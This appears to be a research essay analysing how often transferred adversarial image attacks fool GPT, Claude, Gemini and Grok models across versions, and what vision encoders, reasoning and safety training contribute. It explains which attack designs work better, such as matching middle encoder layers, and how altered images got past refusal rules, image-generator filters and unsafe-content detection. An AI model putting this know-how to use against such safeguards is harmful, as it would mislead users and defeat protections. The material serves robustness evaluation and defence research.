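| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
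| Main comparison | 76% | 60% | 61% |
| Step-size test, at the main step size | 72% | 69% | 69% |
| Budget test, at a budget of 16 | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| Comparison on 1,000 pairs | 61% | 53% | 52% |

The first three rows should all describe the standard attack on 100 pairs. The paper says its standard settings, including a budget of 16, 300 steps and a step size of 1.275, apply unless otherwise noted. It notes no other differences for the step-size and budget tests, though an unreported difference is possible. The original M-Attack's scores are identical in the main comparison and the budget test, so the researchers seem to have reused those results but rerun M-Attack-V2.

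The scores may differ for several reasons. The researchers queried the 2026 models with default sampling, which lets a model give different answers to the same question, but used a setting that removes most of this randomness for older models. The judge's marks can also vary. The researchers also regenerated some sets of altered images on different hardware, though they mention this only for the 1,000-image test and a test of the number of steps.

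A gap between 76% and 58% would be unusual by chance even if the tests had used two separate samples of 100 images. They apparently used the same 100 pairs, so the choice of images can't explain the difference. The paper also reports that Luna's rate ranged from 58% to 80%, with no consistent trend, as the researchers varied two other settings.

This is enough to reverse the order of two models. The attack fools Luna 16 points more often than Astra in the main comparison, but 10 points less often in the budget test. The original M-Attack varied less. Between the main comparison and the step-size test, its rates at the same step size differed by 3 points on Luna, 5 on Astra and 9 on Sol. An interval that allows only for the choice of images therefore understates the uncertainty, and a ranking of the GPT-6 models based on one run would be unreliable.

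### Which faults could create a gap of 66 points

Variation between runs would not explain the whole gap. The largest difference between runs seen for Luna was 18 points. Even if variation had raised GPT-4o's score by that much and lowered Claude 3.5's by as much, correcting both would leave them 30 points apart. Changing the budget and the judge's threshold can nearly close the gap, but only by making the attack fail on almost everything.

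A biased judge could create such a gap, but the bias would have to be very large. AttackVLM scored at most 2% on any of the three models, which suggests that Li and colleagues' judge counted no more than roughly 2% of failures as successes. With a false-positive rate of 2%, GPT-4o's measured 95% implies a true success rate of at least about 95%. For Claude to have the same true rate and still score 29%, the judge would have to miss about 70% of the real successes on Claude while missing almost none on GPT-4o.

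The keyword counts make it very unlikely that the judge created the gap. People chose the keywords by looking at the target images, so this method doesn't depend on how a model describes the target. Under the loosest rule, it gave 82% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude, a gap of 51 points. The judge's scores may still overstate the difference somewhat.

The choice of surrogates, by contrast, has already been enough to make a gap of this size between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 appear or almost vanish. Each success rate may accurately measure how well images made on the chosen surrogates transfer to the model. Treating it as a measure of how well the model resists altered images in general would be, in Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, a failure of conceptual coherence.

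Liang and colleagues' result may be another case of this, or it may come from their yes-or-no question. Asking Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o to describe the same 100 pictures in their own words would have helped separate the two explanations.

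## Whether resistance belongs to a family or to one version

If a company consistently trains its models to withstand altered images, each new version should resist them, even when the company rebuilds other parts of the model. If the resistance comes instead from a vision encoder that happens to differ from the surrogates, it should last only as long as the company keeps that encoder. The next encoder could be much harder or much easier to fool.

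Steady scores don't show whether resistance belongs to a family or to one version, because a company may use the same encoder in several versions. Sudden changes are more informative, especially when a family becomes easier to fool. A company has little reason to give up a defence that works, so a drop suggests that the resistance belonged to one version. A rise fits either view, because a company can start defending its models at any time.

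### The same two attacks on older and newer versions

M-Attack and its successor M-Attack-V2 provide the longest run of similar tests. The first version of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, from February 2026, covered GPT-5 and Claude 4, and the autumn 2026 version covers six newer models. All rates below come from tests on 100 image pairs with a perturbation budget of 16, where any judge score above 0.3 counts as a success.

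| Tested model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% | GPT-4o |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 67% | GPT-4o |
| Claude 4 | 8% | 30% | GPT-4o |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% | GPT-4o |
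| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | GPT-6.1 Sol |

In early 2025, GPT was the easiest family to fool and Claude was the hardest. By autumn 2026, the GPT-6 models were the hardest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about as easy to fool as Gemini 3.8 Flash. M-Attack's success rate is 45 percentage points higher on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% interval of roughly 33 to 57.

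Variation between runs is too small to explain this reversal. M-Attack-V2's success rates on the GPT-6 models vary between tests, but the highest under the standard settings is 76%, compared with 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three GPT-6 models had lower rates in the check on 1,000 pairs than in the main comparison, so the first 100 pairs did not exaggerate their resistance. The check did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was tested on only 100 pairs, but 97 successes in 100 make a true rate below about 91% unlikely.

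The change of judge is a bigger obstacle to reading the table as one series. There are signs that the scoring of newer models counted attacks as successful more readily. If so, GPT's resistance grew by more than the table suggests, and part of Claude's apparent loss of resistance may come from the change of judge. The evidence on Claude therefore needs support from tests that scored old and new models in the same way.

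### Linking the older versions to the newer ones

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two versions each of GPT, Gemini and Claude in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They used 1,000 pairs and the usual budget of 16, but counted an attack as successful only if its judge score was above 0.5, so their rates are lower than those in the table above. MPCAttack combines CLIP surrogates with other kinds of encoders, and PRAF-Attack is the researchers' own method.

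| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 44.2% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 38.3% | 72.9% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 81.3% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

By May 2026, when this study appeared, GPT was already harder to fool than Claude under all four attacks.

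These figures can be compared with earlier ones for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, because the first version of the M-Attack-V2 paper also reports results for 1,000 pairs at a threshold of 0.5. On GPT-4o, M-Attack scored 61.4% in that paper and 68.1% in the later study, while M-Attack-V2 scored 87.1% and 83.9%. On Gemini 2.5, the two studies differed by 10 percentage points for M-Attack and 4 for M-Attack-V2. The studies therefore agree fairly well on the models they share.

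At the same threshold, M-Attack had fooled Claude 3.7 only 5.7% of the time, and M-Attack-V2 had fooled it 12.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured rates on Claude 4.6 that were 39 and 52 percentage points higher, respectively. A more lenient judge is very unlikely to explain increases that large, because GPT-4o's rates barely changed.

AnyAttack's early and 2026 results can't be linked in this way. The attack fooled GPT-4o 42% of the time in early 2025 but only 0.9% of the time in the 2026 test. The stricter threshold can't be the main reason, since M-Attack's score fell far less, so the two groups probably ran AnyAttack differently. Comparing its early score on GPT-4o with its 2026 score of 1.0% on GPT-5.4 would suggest a large gain in resistance, but this is an artefact, because the attack scored about as low on GPT-4o in the 2026 test.

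A second study from May 2026 supports the new order. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran M-Attack on 1,000 pairs with three CLIP encoders as surrogates and GPT-4o as the judge. The average similarity between a model's description of the altered image and its description of the target image, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

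- 0.433 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.402 for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 0.310 for Gemini 3 Flash
- 0.272 for GPT-5.2 and 0.268 for GPT-5.4

Wang and colleagues found similar averages under the same attack, with 0.389 for Claude 4.6, 0.297 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.255 for GPT-5.4. Both groups found the same order among the three families, though they drew their images from the same two public collections.

### Claude's changes in both directions

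Claude 3.5 and 3.7 had similar scores, which made their resistance look like a family trait. Claude 4 was much harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 37% to 8%, a drop of about five standard errors, and the share of matching keywords fell from 31% to 12%. The resistance largely disappeared somewhere between Claude 4 and Claude 4.6. It weakened further in Claude 4.7, where all four attacks in Wang and colleagues' table did 5 to 9 points better than on 4.6.

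A lasting policy doesn't predict these scores. If safety training explains them, Anthropic must have strengthened a defence for Claude 4 and weakened or dropped it a few versions later. This is possible, because adversarial training makes open models worse at reading text in pictures, and a company might give up some robustness to avoid that. But resistance would then depend on which encoder each version used, and the family name would still predict it poorly.

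Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet are different sizes, yet their average similarity scores were only 0.03 apart, while Claude 4 and Claude 4.6 behaved very differently. A company may well use the same encoder in models it releases together and could change it between generations.

The documented handling of images doesn't explain the change. Claude 4.6 was already easy to fool before the size limit rose with Claude 4.7, and the small test pictures are far below either limit. Patch size is also a poor explanation for Claude 4's low scores. Hu and colleagues measured 14-pixel patches in both Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, so Anthropic would have had to change the patch size for Claude 4 and then change it back.

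Improved vision might be part of the explanation. A successful alteration plants traces of the target image in the picture, and a model that detects faint detail better may also detect those traces better. If that were the main cause, though, GPT should also have become easier to fool, but it became harder. Wang and colleagues say only that "multiple factors" may influence the differences between versions and that a newer model isn't necessarily more robust.

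### GPT's resistance began before GPT-6

Up to GPT-5, every large GPT model these researchers tested was easy to fool. M-Attack scored 95% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 98% on GPT-5, and it still scored at least 93% when GPT-5 reasoned for longer. M-Attack-V2 scored 98% on o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons.

The figures from May 2026 suggest that most of the apparently sudden change between GPT-5 and GPT-6, seen in the 40% on GPT-6 Astra, happened before GPT-6. GPT-5.2's average similarity was 0.272, about half the 0.537 that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4o. GPT-5 had scored as high as GPT-4o under M-Attack, so its average was probably also near 0.5. The fall would then have come between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The average hardly moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so the change looks more like a single replacement than a gradual improvement through training.

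Later GPT-5 models kept this resistance. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1,000 pairs. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the better of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack succeeded only 25.0% of the time.

GPT's smaller models may have become more resistant sooner. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes an attack that alters both a picture and its caption, using the public model ALBEF as the surrogate. The researchers asked four small GPT models whether the picture and caption matched. The attack succeeded 72.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72.4% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but 34.6% on GPT-5 Nano and 49.5% on GPT-5 Mini. The success rates of two older attacks fell even more, from about 62% to between 18% and 23%.

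GPT-5 Nano and Mini appeared to resist altered pictures while the full-size GPT-5 did not, possibly because OpenAI gave them a different encoder. But the attack they resisted has little in common with M-Attack. It also changes the captions, so the small models may just have handled altered text better.

### Gemini and Grok

Gemini's scores don't rise or fall steadily from one version to the next either. M-Attack fooled Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about equally often, at 78% and 83%. In Wang and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded 16 percentage points less often on Gemini 3.1 than on Gemini 2.5. In autumn 2026, M-Attack fooled Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% of the time.

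The last two figures come from different thresholds. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised M-Attack's rate by about 18 points, from 53.9% to 71.4%. A similar increase would put Gemini 3.1 at around 45%, about half the rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models therefore probably became less resistant after 3.1, though the judge also changed, and a Flash model may not have the same encoder as a larger Gemini model.

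Gemini 3.1's resistance depended heavily on the attack. MPCAttack, which uses more varied surrogates than M-Attack-V2, did 19 points better against Gemini 3.1 but only 1 point better against GPT-5.4. The gap between the two models was 7 points with M-Attack-V2 and 24 with MPCAttack.

The tests with M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 cover only one version of Grok, 4.7. The earlier results for Grok 4.2 come from tests that used celebrity portraits and addressed a different question. These results can't show whether xAI's models have always been this easy to fool.

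### What may have changed in GPT

OpenAI could have changed how its system processes a picture, how it trains the model, or the encoder itself.

OpenAI's guide records a change in image processing. GPT-4o apparently enlarges small test pictures, whereas GPT-6 Astra would leave them at their original size. In Hu and colleagues' test, designing alterations for different kinds of processing changed the success rate on GPT-4o by up to 24 points. M-Attack's success rate fell by 55 points between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, so the new processing might explain some of the fall but probably not most of it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not protected, even though Claude also leaves such small pictures at their original size. GPT-6 Astra might also use an undocumented step, such as purification.

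GPT-5.2 already resisted M-Attack, so techniques that first appeared in GPT-6 can't have caused the main change. This weakens the case that the cause was the new safety training that OpenAI credits with making GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak. OpenAI could have trained an earlier model on altered images without saying so. If it used methods like those that work in open models, it would have had to train the encoder, and outsiders would then see the same sudden change as if OpenAI had replaced the encoder for other reasons.

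Results at small perturbation budgets offer a rough way to tell these explanations apart. Adversarially trained open encoders are best protected against changes no larger than those used in training. If OpenAI had done such training and Google had not, GPT-6.1 Sol should have had a clear advantage over Gemini 3.8 Flash at a budget of 4. But M-Attack-V2 fooled each model 20% of the time at that budget, and a large gap appeared only at 16. This is weak evidence against adversarial training as the explanation, since OpenAI may have trained with larger changes and Google may have done some adversarial training too.

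Stronger evidence comes from attacks that match more of the surrogates' internal processing. An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers. M-Attack compares only the last layer's output, while PRAF-Attack also compares selected middle layers. PRAF-Attack also moves from a coarse version of the target image to a detailed one, but this mattered less in Wang and colleagues' tests. In their trial on 100 pairs, removing the middle-layer comparison reduced success from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, from 76% to 51% on Gemini 3.1, and from 76% to 60% on Claude 4.6.

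Much of GPT-5.4's apparent resistance was thus due to earlier attacks relying on the last layer. In the full test, PRAF-Attack scored 22.5 points higher than MPCAttack on GPT-5.4, compared with 2 to 8 points higher on the other five models. A ceiling effect can't explain the small gain on Claude 4.6, from 67.1% to 69.2%, because both scores are well below 100%.

The GPT-5.6 models responded similarly to the new attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7% on Luna, by 29 points on Sol and by 30 on Terra, but by only 7 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Yuan and colleagues' attack, which concentrates on fine detail in the encodings, instead improved most over M-Attack-V2 on Claude, by 12.3 points on Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Sonnet 4.6. In these tests,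 the family on which an attack gained most depended on what the attack compared. If each family had a general defence of a certain strength, both attacks should have gained most on the family with the strongest defence.

Changing the surrogates also helps attacks on GPT-6, but only a little. In the M-Attack-V2 paper, adding two non-CLIP surrogates produced three gains of 7 to 14 points. Each gain was within the variation between runs, although all three went in the same direction. Changing the surrogates made a far larger difference on Claude 3.7.

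The most likely of the three explanations is a new encoder that resembles the usual surrogates less than GPT-4o's did. It would account for the sudden fall, the steady scores after it and the large gains from attacks that use the middle layers. Some added robustness is also possible, because GPT-5.4 was still the hardest of the six models to fool under PRAF-Attack, 8 points below Claude 4.6 and 32 below GPT-4o. The remaining resistance could come from moderate adversarial training, or from an encoder that even the best surrogates match poorly.

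## Whether safety training can act on an attack that changes what the model sees

A new encoder or adversarial training would change what a model sees in an altered picture. Safety training in the usual sense comes later and changes only how the model responds. Zhang and colleagues argue that this later training is irrelevant to misperception attacks. In their test with the acne drug, the models gave honest advice about the wrong product, and more training in honesty or refusal wouldn't change that. They conclude that the unsolved problem is how encoders represent pictures.

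If this argument is right, this kind of safety training can't explain any difference between model families on misperception tests. The paper's experiments support the argument for answers that depend only on what the picture shows. But many answers also depend on what the model has already learned and on which questions it refuses, and training can affect both.

### An attacker with full control of perception

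Zhang and colleagues start with a hypothetical attacker, the "perception oracle", who can show people one picture and the model another. Real image alterations only approximate this, so an adversarial image can't achieve anything the oracle can't.

The attacker needs a question whose honest answer, based on the picture the model receives, misleads people who see something else. Suppose people see a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, while the model receives a photograph of Elon Musk. If someone asks "who is it?", the model names Musk, and readers connect the name with the headline. A model with access to the news won't name Musk when asked who died today, because that answer would be dishonest whatever photograph it received.

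Developers can train models to check claims against other sources, which leaves an attacker fewer questions on which the attack works. Checking doesn't help when the question is about the picture itself. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that its encoding matched that of an edible oyster mushroom, and Grok confirmed that it was safe to eat. Looking the picture up may not help either. After they altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

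### Different tasks, different rankings

Zhang and colleagues also altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the first moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They used the phrase "fake news" as the target instead of another picture, which is possible because CLIP encodes matching words and pictures similarly. They asked six models whether each photograph was authentic, repeating the question five times per model. The table compares the results with those for the single photograph of the acne drug, which they also showed to each model five times.

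| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Acne drug called safe in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | every time |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | every time |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | every time |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | every time |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | every time |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | no, recognised the drug |

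Claude resisted best on the photographs but gave the dangerous answer about the drug every time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. A different Gemini model, built to generate images, called every photograph fake, so the table doesn't show a single Gemini model doing well on one task and badly on the other. Eight photographs are too few to rank models with similar scores, such as Claude and Qwen, which gave the wrong answer 15 and 19 times out of 40.

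More surprisingly, Claude and GPT changed places between the two sets of tests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which asked for a description, M-Attack fooled Claude 4.6 about twice as often as GPT-5.4. On the historical photographs, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer nearly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks differed, so this may be another effect of the method. But the tasks also differ in how much the model's own knowledge can help. All of these models were trained on a lot of text about the moon landing, so one that still partly recognises the photograph can answer from that knowledge, while a model that mistakes a box of acne pills for vitamins has no comparable knowledge to draw on.

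The answers to the repeated questions give some evidence that knowledge or judgement did play a part. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five tries. Claude gave 15 wrong answers in total. Since at least one was on each of those seven photographs, Claude can have been wrong all five times on at most two, so it must have given both answers to at least five. An encoder normally turns the same picture into the same numbers each time. The variation therefore probably arose in the language part, which means that the encoding did not determine the answer.

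Training could change the model's answer in such cases, for instance by making it less likely to call a famous event fabricated. It is unclear whether Anthropic's training did this, because Claude's encoder may have passed on a weaker "fake news" signal than Grok's did. The published rates also cover only altered photographs, so they don't show how often each model calls an unaltered news photograph fake.

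### Refusal as a separate barrier

Zhang and colleagues' test with celebrity portraits left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which decline to name people in pictures. Grok 4.2 named the wrong person the attacker intended in 54.4% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%.

A rule against naming people blocks the harm regardless of how well the encoder works. To follow it, a model only has to detect that the picture shows a person, and that is still true after an attacker makes one face resemble another. Zhang and colleagues also showed Claude a computer-generated portrait of a woman next to a copy altered to match a man. Claude declined to identify anyone, as usual, but described two people of different genders. The alteration had changed what Claude saw, and the rule only kept Claude from naming anyone.

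The rule was less firm than the exclusion suggests. In one trial the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest to match a photograph of Musk, then asked whom the article was about. Claude and GPT declined to answer, while Grok and Qwen named Musk every time. A second screenshot showed an obituary of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, whose name appeared in the text, and this time Claude and GPT also named Musk in every attempt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first article triggered the refusals because it presented its subject as a drug dealer. If so, the article's topic determined whether Claude and GPT appeared to resist the attack every time or never, and a test using only one of the articles would have missed this.

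Many rules apply only when the model recognises what a picture shows, so they can fail when it misperceives the picture. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to generate a picture of any of ten public figures smoking a cigar by a pool. When the researchers altered the photographs to match computer-generated faces, it carried out 86 of 100 requests. The image generators that had refused to turn explicit photographs into cartoons accepted 70% to 100% of the versions altered to imitate toys, depending on the generator and the kind of toy.

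The same thing happens when a model's whole task is to detect unsafe pictures. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if pictures contained a specified kind of unsafe content, such as violence or illegal activity. Its attack, O-Attack, lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models justified their answers by describing harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall. Training a model to be stricter about violence would help little here, because the model no longer finds any violence in the picture.

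O-Attack also tests the idea that some models have learned to treat altered pictures in general as suspect. It uses the same three surrogates and perturbation budget as M-Attack, but it compares several of the encoders' late layers instead of only the last, and it uses captions as well as pictures. When Nie and colleagues asked for descriptions, M-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 29.1% of the time and Claude 4.6 42.8% of the time. O-Attack fooled them 77.2% and 81.6% of the time, which reduced the gap from 14 points to 4, although it changed the pixels only slightly more on average. If GPT-5.4 had led because it was trained to treat noisy pictures as suspect, it should have kept more of that lead.

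### Readable text in the picture

Text inside a picture gives a model a second source of evidence. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in the two news articles, the attack failed on every model. It worked only when they altered the whole screenshot, including the letters. Even then, it failed if the question directed the model to the text. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the full article and gave the right name.

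The models often repeated some of the original text in their answers, even with the larger budget needed for the medicine boxes. Llama 4 Maverick named the right man in the obituary every time, perhaps because it relied more on the words than the other models did.

Success rates on pictures with lettering depend partly on how well a model reads and how much weight it gives the text. Companies train models to read well because customers upload documents, so a model family could gain some protection without any work on safety. Developers could also teach a model to compare the text with the rest of the picture and report a conflict. Adversarial training of the encoder might make this harder, since it made the open model LLaVA worse at reading text. The photographs in the M-Attack tests are mostly of objects and scenes, so reading ability probably has little effect on those scores.

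### Whether longer reasoning helps

Companies train many recent models to reason in writing before they answer. This might protect against misperception if the model used the reasoning to check its first interpretation of the image. Several groups have compared models or settings that differ mainly in the amount of reasoning.

| Models or settings compared | Attack | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
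|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | M-Attack | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard and thinking versions | M-Attack | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7, without and with thinking | M-Attack | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-5, low and high effort | M-Attack | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5, low and high effort | M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning and high effort | O-Attack | 64% | 70% |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, who suggest that the paired models have similar vision components and reason only in text. If the encoder already represents a dog as a boat, the model reasons about a boat. Claude's two scores support this explanation. Claude 3.7 was about as hard to fool with thinking as without it, and far harder to fool than o1, so whatever protected it was probably in place before the reasoning began.

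The GPT-5 results are consistent with a small benefit from more reasoning. At medium effort, both M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 succeeded 96% of the time. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% at low effort to 93% at high effort, which could be chance with 100 pictures. But the share of answers that matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords also fell, from 89% to 80% with M-Attack and from 92% to 88% with M-Attack-V2. Reasoning may have removed some of the target's details from the answers without correcting the main mistake.

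M-Attack-V2 fooled OpenAI's o3 98% of the time, even though o3 can zoom in on pictures. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes a case where o3 marked the centre of an altered picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but still gave an answer close to the attack's target image. o3 detected something odd but did not treat its own reading as unreliable.

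Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that attacks did not consistently succeed less often as effort increased. In one example, GPT-5.5 resisted an image when it answered directly but described the target image when it reasoned at high effort. The rise from 64% to 70% in the table is too small to show that reasoning generally makes models easier to fool, but it gives no sign that reasoning protects them. These results fit McDonald and colleagues' experiments on open models, where longer reasoning helped significantly only after adversarial training of the encoder.

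A model's written reasoning can still help a reader notice the error. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of worn-out shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, and Grok recommended the shoes for their "Air Jordan styling". A buyer looking at an unbranded pair might find that strange. When they altered a box of the painkiller Tylenol to match an acne drug, Grok named the acne drug in its long warning. An attacker who controls the question can keep such clues out of the response by asking for a one-sentence answer. Where ordinary users write the questions, training a model to state what it sees in the picture would make the error easier to catch, though it would not change the measured attack success rate.

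### Why image jailbreaks behave differently

Refusal training should affect image jailbreaks more directly than other image attacks, since a jailbreak is meant to change how the model behaves. But a low success rate is poor evidence of such training, because image jailbreaks made on one model rarely work on another anyway.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 open models. They used either one model or several together to compute images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests in general. The images worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others. This was true whether or not the models shared a vision encoder or language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The images partly transferred only between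 versions of one model saved at different points in training, and between models with the same starting point and slightly different training data.

A company could therefore do no refusal training and still see nearly every transferred image jailbreak fail. Misperception images made on OpenFlamingo badly misled LLaVA, which uses the same encoder, but the jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested transferred no better between models that shared an encoder.

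In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the difference between changing a model's input and changing the numbers that represent that input inside the model. Two models can give the same answers to every input and still represent those inputs with different numbers.

For example, suppose one model represents an input as (2, 3), multiplies these numbers by the weights 5 and −1, and adds the results to get 10 − 3 = 7. A second model stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (3, 2), with the weights −1 and 5, so it also outputs 7. The two models give the same output for every input, so an attacker who changes the input changes both outputs by the same amount. But if the attacker adds 1 to the first stored number, the first model's output rises to 12 and the second model's falls to 6.

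Real models store thousands of numbers, which makes a match by luck very unlikely. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with H numbers in each, the share of the effect that carries over has an average size of about:

√( 2 ÷ (π × H) )

With 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%, and half of the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks don't belong with the attacks that transfer, even though an altered picture is a change to the input. Text is the language part's native input, while a picture reaches it through a connecting layer as a list of numbers, much as if someone had adjusted its internal state directly. In the open models they examined, no two connecting layers represented the same pictures in similar ways. When they left out the encoder and the connecting layer and computed a jailbreak directly on the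 numbers that enter the language part, the jailbreak transferred. Text jailbreaks also transferred, with success rates from 0% to 100% when they computed them on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others.

The explanation fits Schaeffer and colleagues' two exceptions, because versions of one model store their results in nearly the same way. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models without vision, where attacks on internal numbers transferred between 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model but almost never between models from different companies.

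It can also explain why misperception attacks succeed, even though they too pass through each model's connecting layer. These attacks make the encoder represent a dog as it would represent a boat. Each model's connecting layer, which is trained to pass on a boat as a boat, then passes on the dog as a boat. The attacks therefore require only that different encoders group pictures in similar ways, and don't depend on the exact numbers that reach the language part. Nie and colleagues found signs of this similarity when they compared two CLIP encoders with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 on 1,000 captioned pictures. The relationships among the pictures were similar from one encoder to another, and in some cases most similar in layers shortly before the last.

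Gupta and colleagues studied open models with a separate encoder and connecting layer, but commercial models may combine pictures and text in other ways. They also mention research suggesting that the internal representations of large models are becoming more alike. If that continues, image jailbreaks could begin to transfer, and refusal training would matter more for the results.

### Where training in conduct could lower a score

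Safety training has its clearest effect when the model interprets the picture correctly and the remaining issue is how it responds. Image jailbreaks and written instructions inside a picture may be such cases. A developer can train the model to refuse the request or ignore the instruction, and tests that attack the finished model directly can measure the result. Transferred jailbreaks are a poor measure of it because they often fail for other reasons.

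Training can lower the success rate of a misperception attack by giving the model a rule that doesn't depend on the detail the attacker changed, such as never naming anyone. It can also teach the model to rely on its general knowledge or on text in the picture. Training has few such ways to help when a test only asks for a description of an ordinary scene, because no rule forbids describing a boat and the model's general knowledge gives it no reason to doubt that one is there.

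The remaining possibility is to train the model to recognise tampered pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that some models can already do this to some extent. When shown a portrait beside its altered copy and asked which one someone had manipulated, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all chose correctly and pointed to the visible noise. That is much easier than judging a single picture without a hint, and a model that notices something odd may still report the target image, as o3 did. Warning prompts barely helped LLaVA with an ordinary encoder, though training might achieve more.

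A model trained in this way should often give vague or suspicious answers to altered pictures, and Li and colleagues' counts of vague answers allow a rough check for early 2025. AnyAttack fooled Claude 3.5 about half as often as GPT-4o, but vague answers made up 13% of the failed attacks on both models. If wariness explained Claude's greater resistance, that share should have been higher for Claude. Claude usually gave a definite description, which suggests that the alterations affected its perception less.

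## What black-box results can establish about hidden training

Counting vague answers helps to separate what a model saw from how it answered. A success rate can't do this on its own, because it combines three steps. The alteration has to shift the model's perception to the target image, the answer has to report what the model now perceives, and the judge has to count that answer as a success:

success rate = P(shift) × P(report) × P(count)

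P(report) applies only to images on which perception shifted, and P(count) applies only to answers that report the target. The formula ignores failed attacks that the judge scores as successes, which seem to have been rare in the M-Attack tests. The probabilities below are invented.

| Imaginary model | P(shift) | P(report) | P(count) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the surrogates | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 29% |
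| Often refuses | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 29% |
| Badly judged | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 29% |

Poor transfer, frequent refusal and a poor judge can all produce the same overall success rate. Better surrogates could greatly raise the success rate on the model that differs most from the current ones, but would hardly affect the model that often refuses, because the attack already shifts that model's perception of the image 97% of the time.

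Real models can also score alike for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, like Claude and GPT, scored zero on Zhang and colleagues' altered article about a drug arrest. But Gemini and Llama didn't refuse to answer; they named neither Elon Musk nor the article's true subject. Gemini, Claude and GPT all named Musk every time on the altered obituary, so their zeros on the first article were weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change what they saw.

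### What a transfer score proves

A successful transfer attack proves that the tested model is at least that vulnerable. Let V be the share of test pictures for which some alteration within the budget would fool the model, and T the share that a particular attack fools. Then:

V ≥ T

There is no matching upper limit. V could be 100% even if T were zero, because the attack may have missed the alterations that work.

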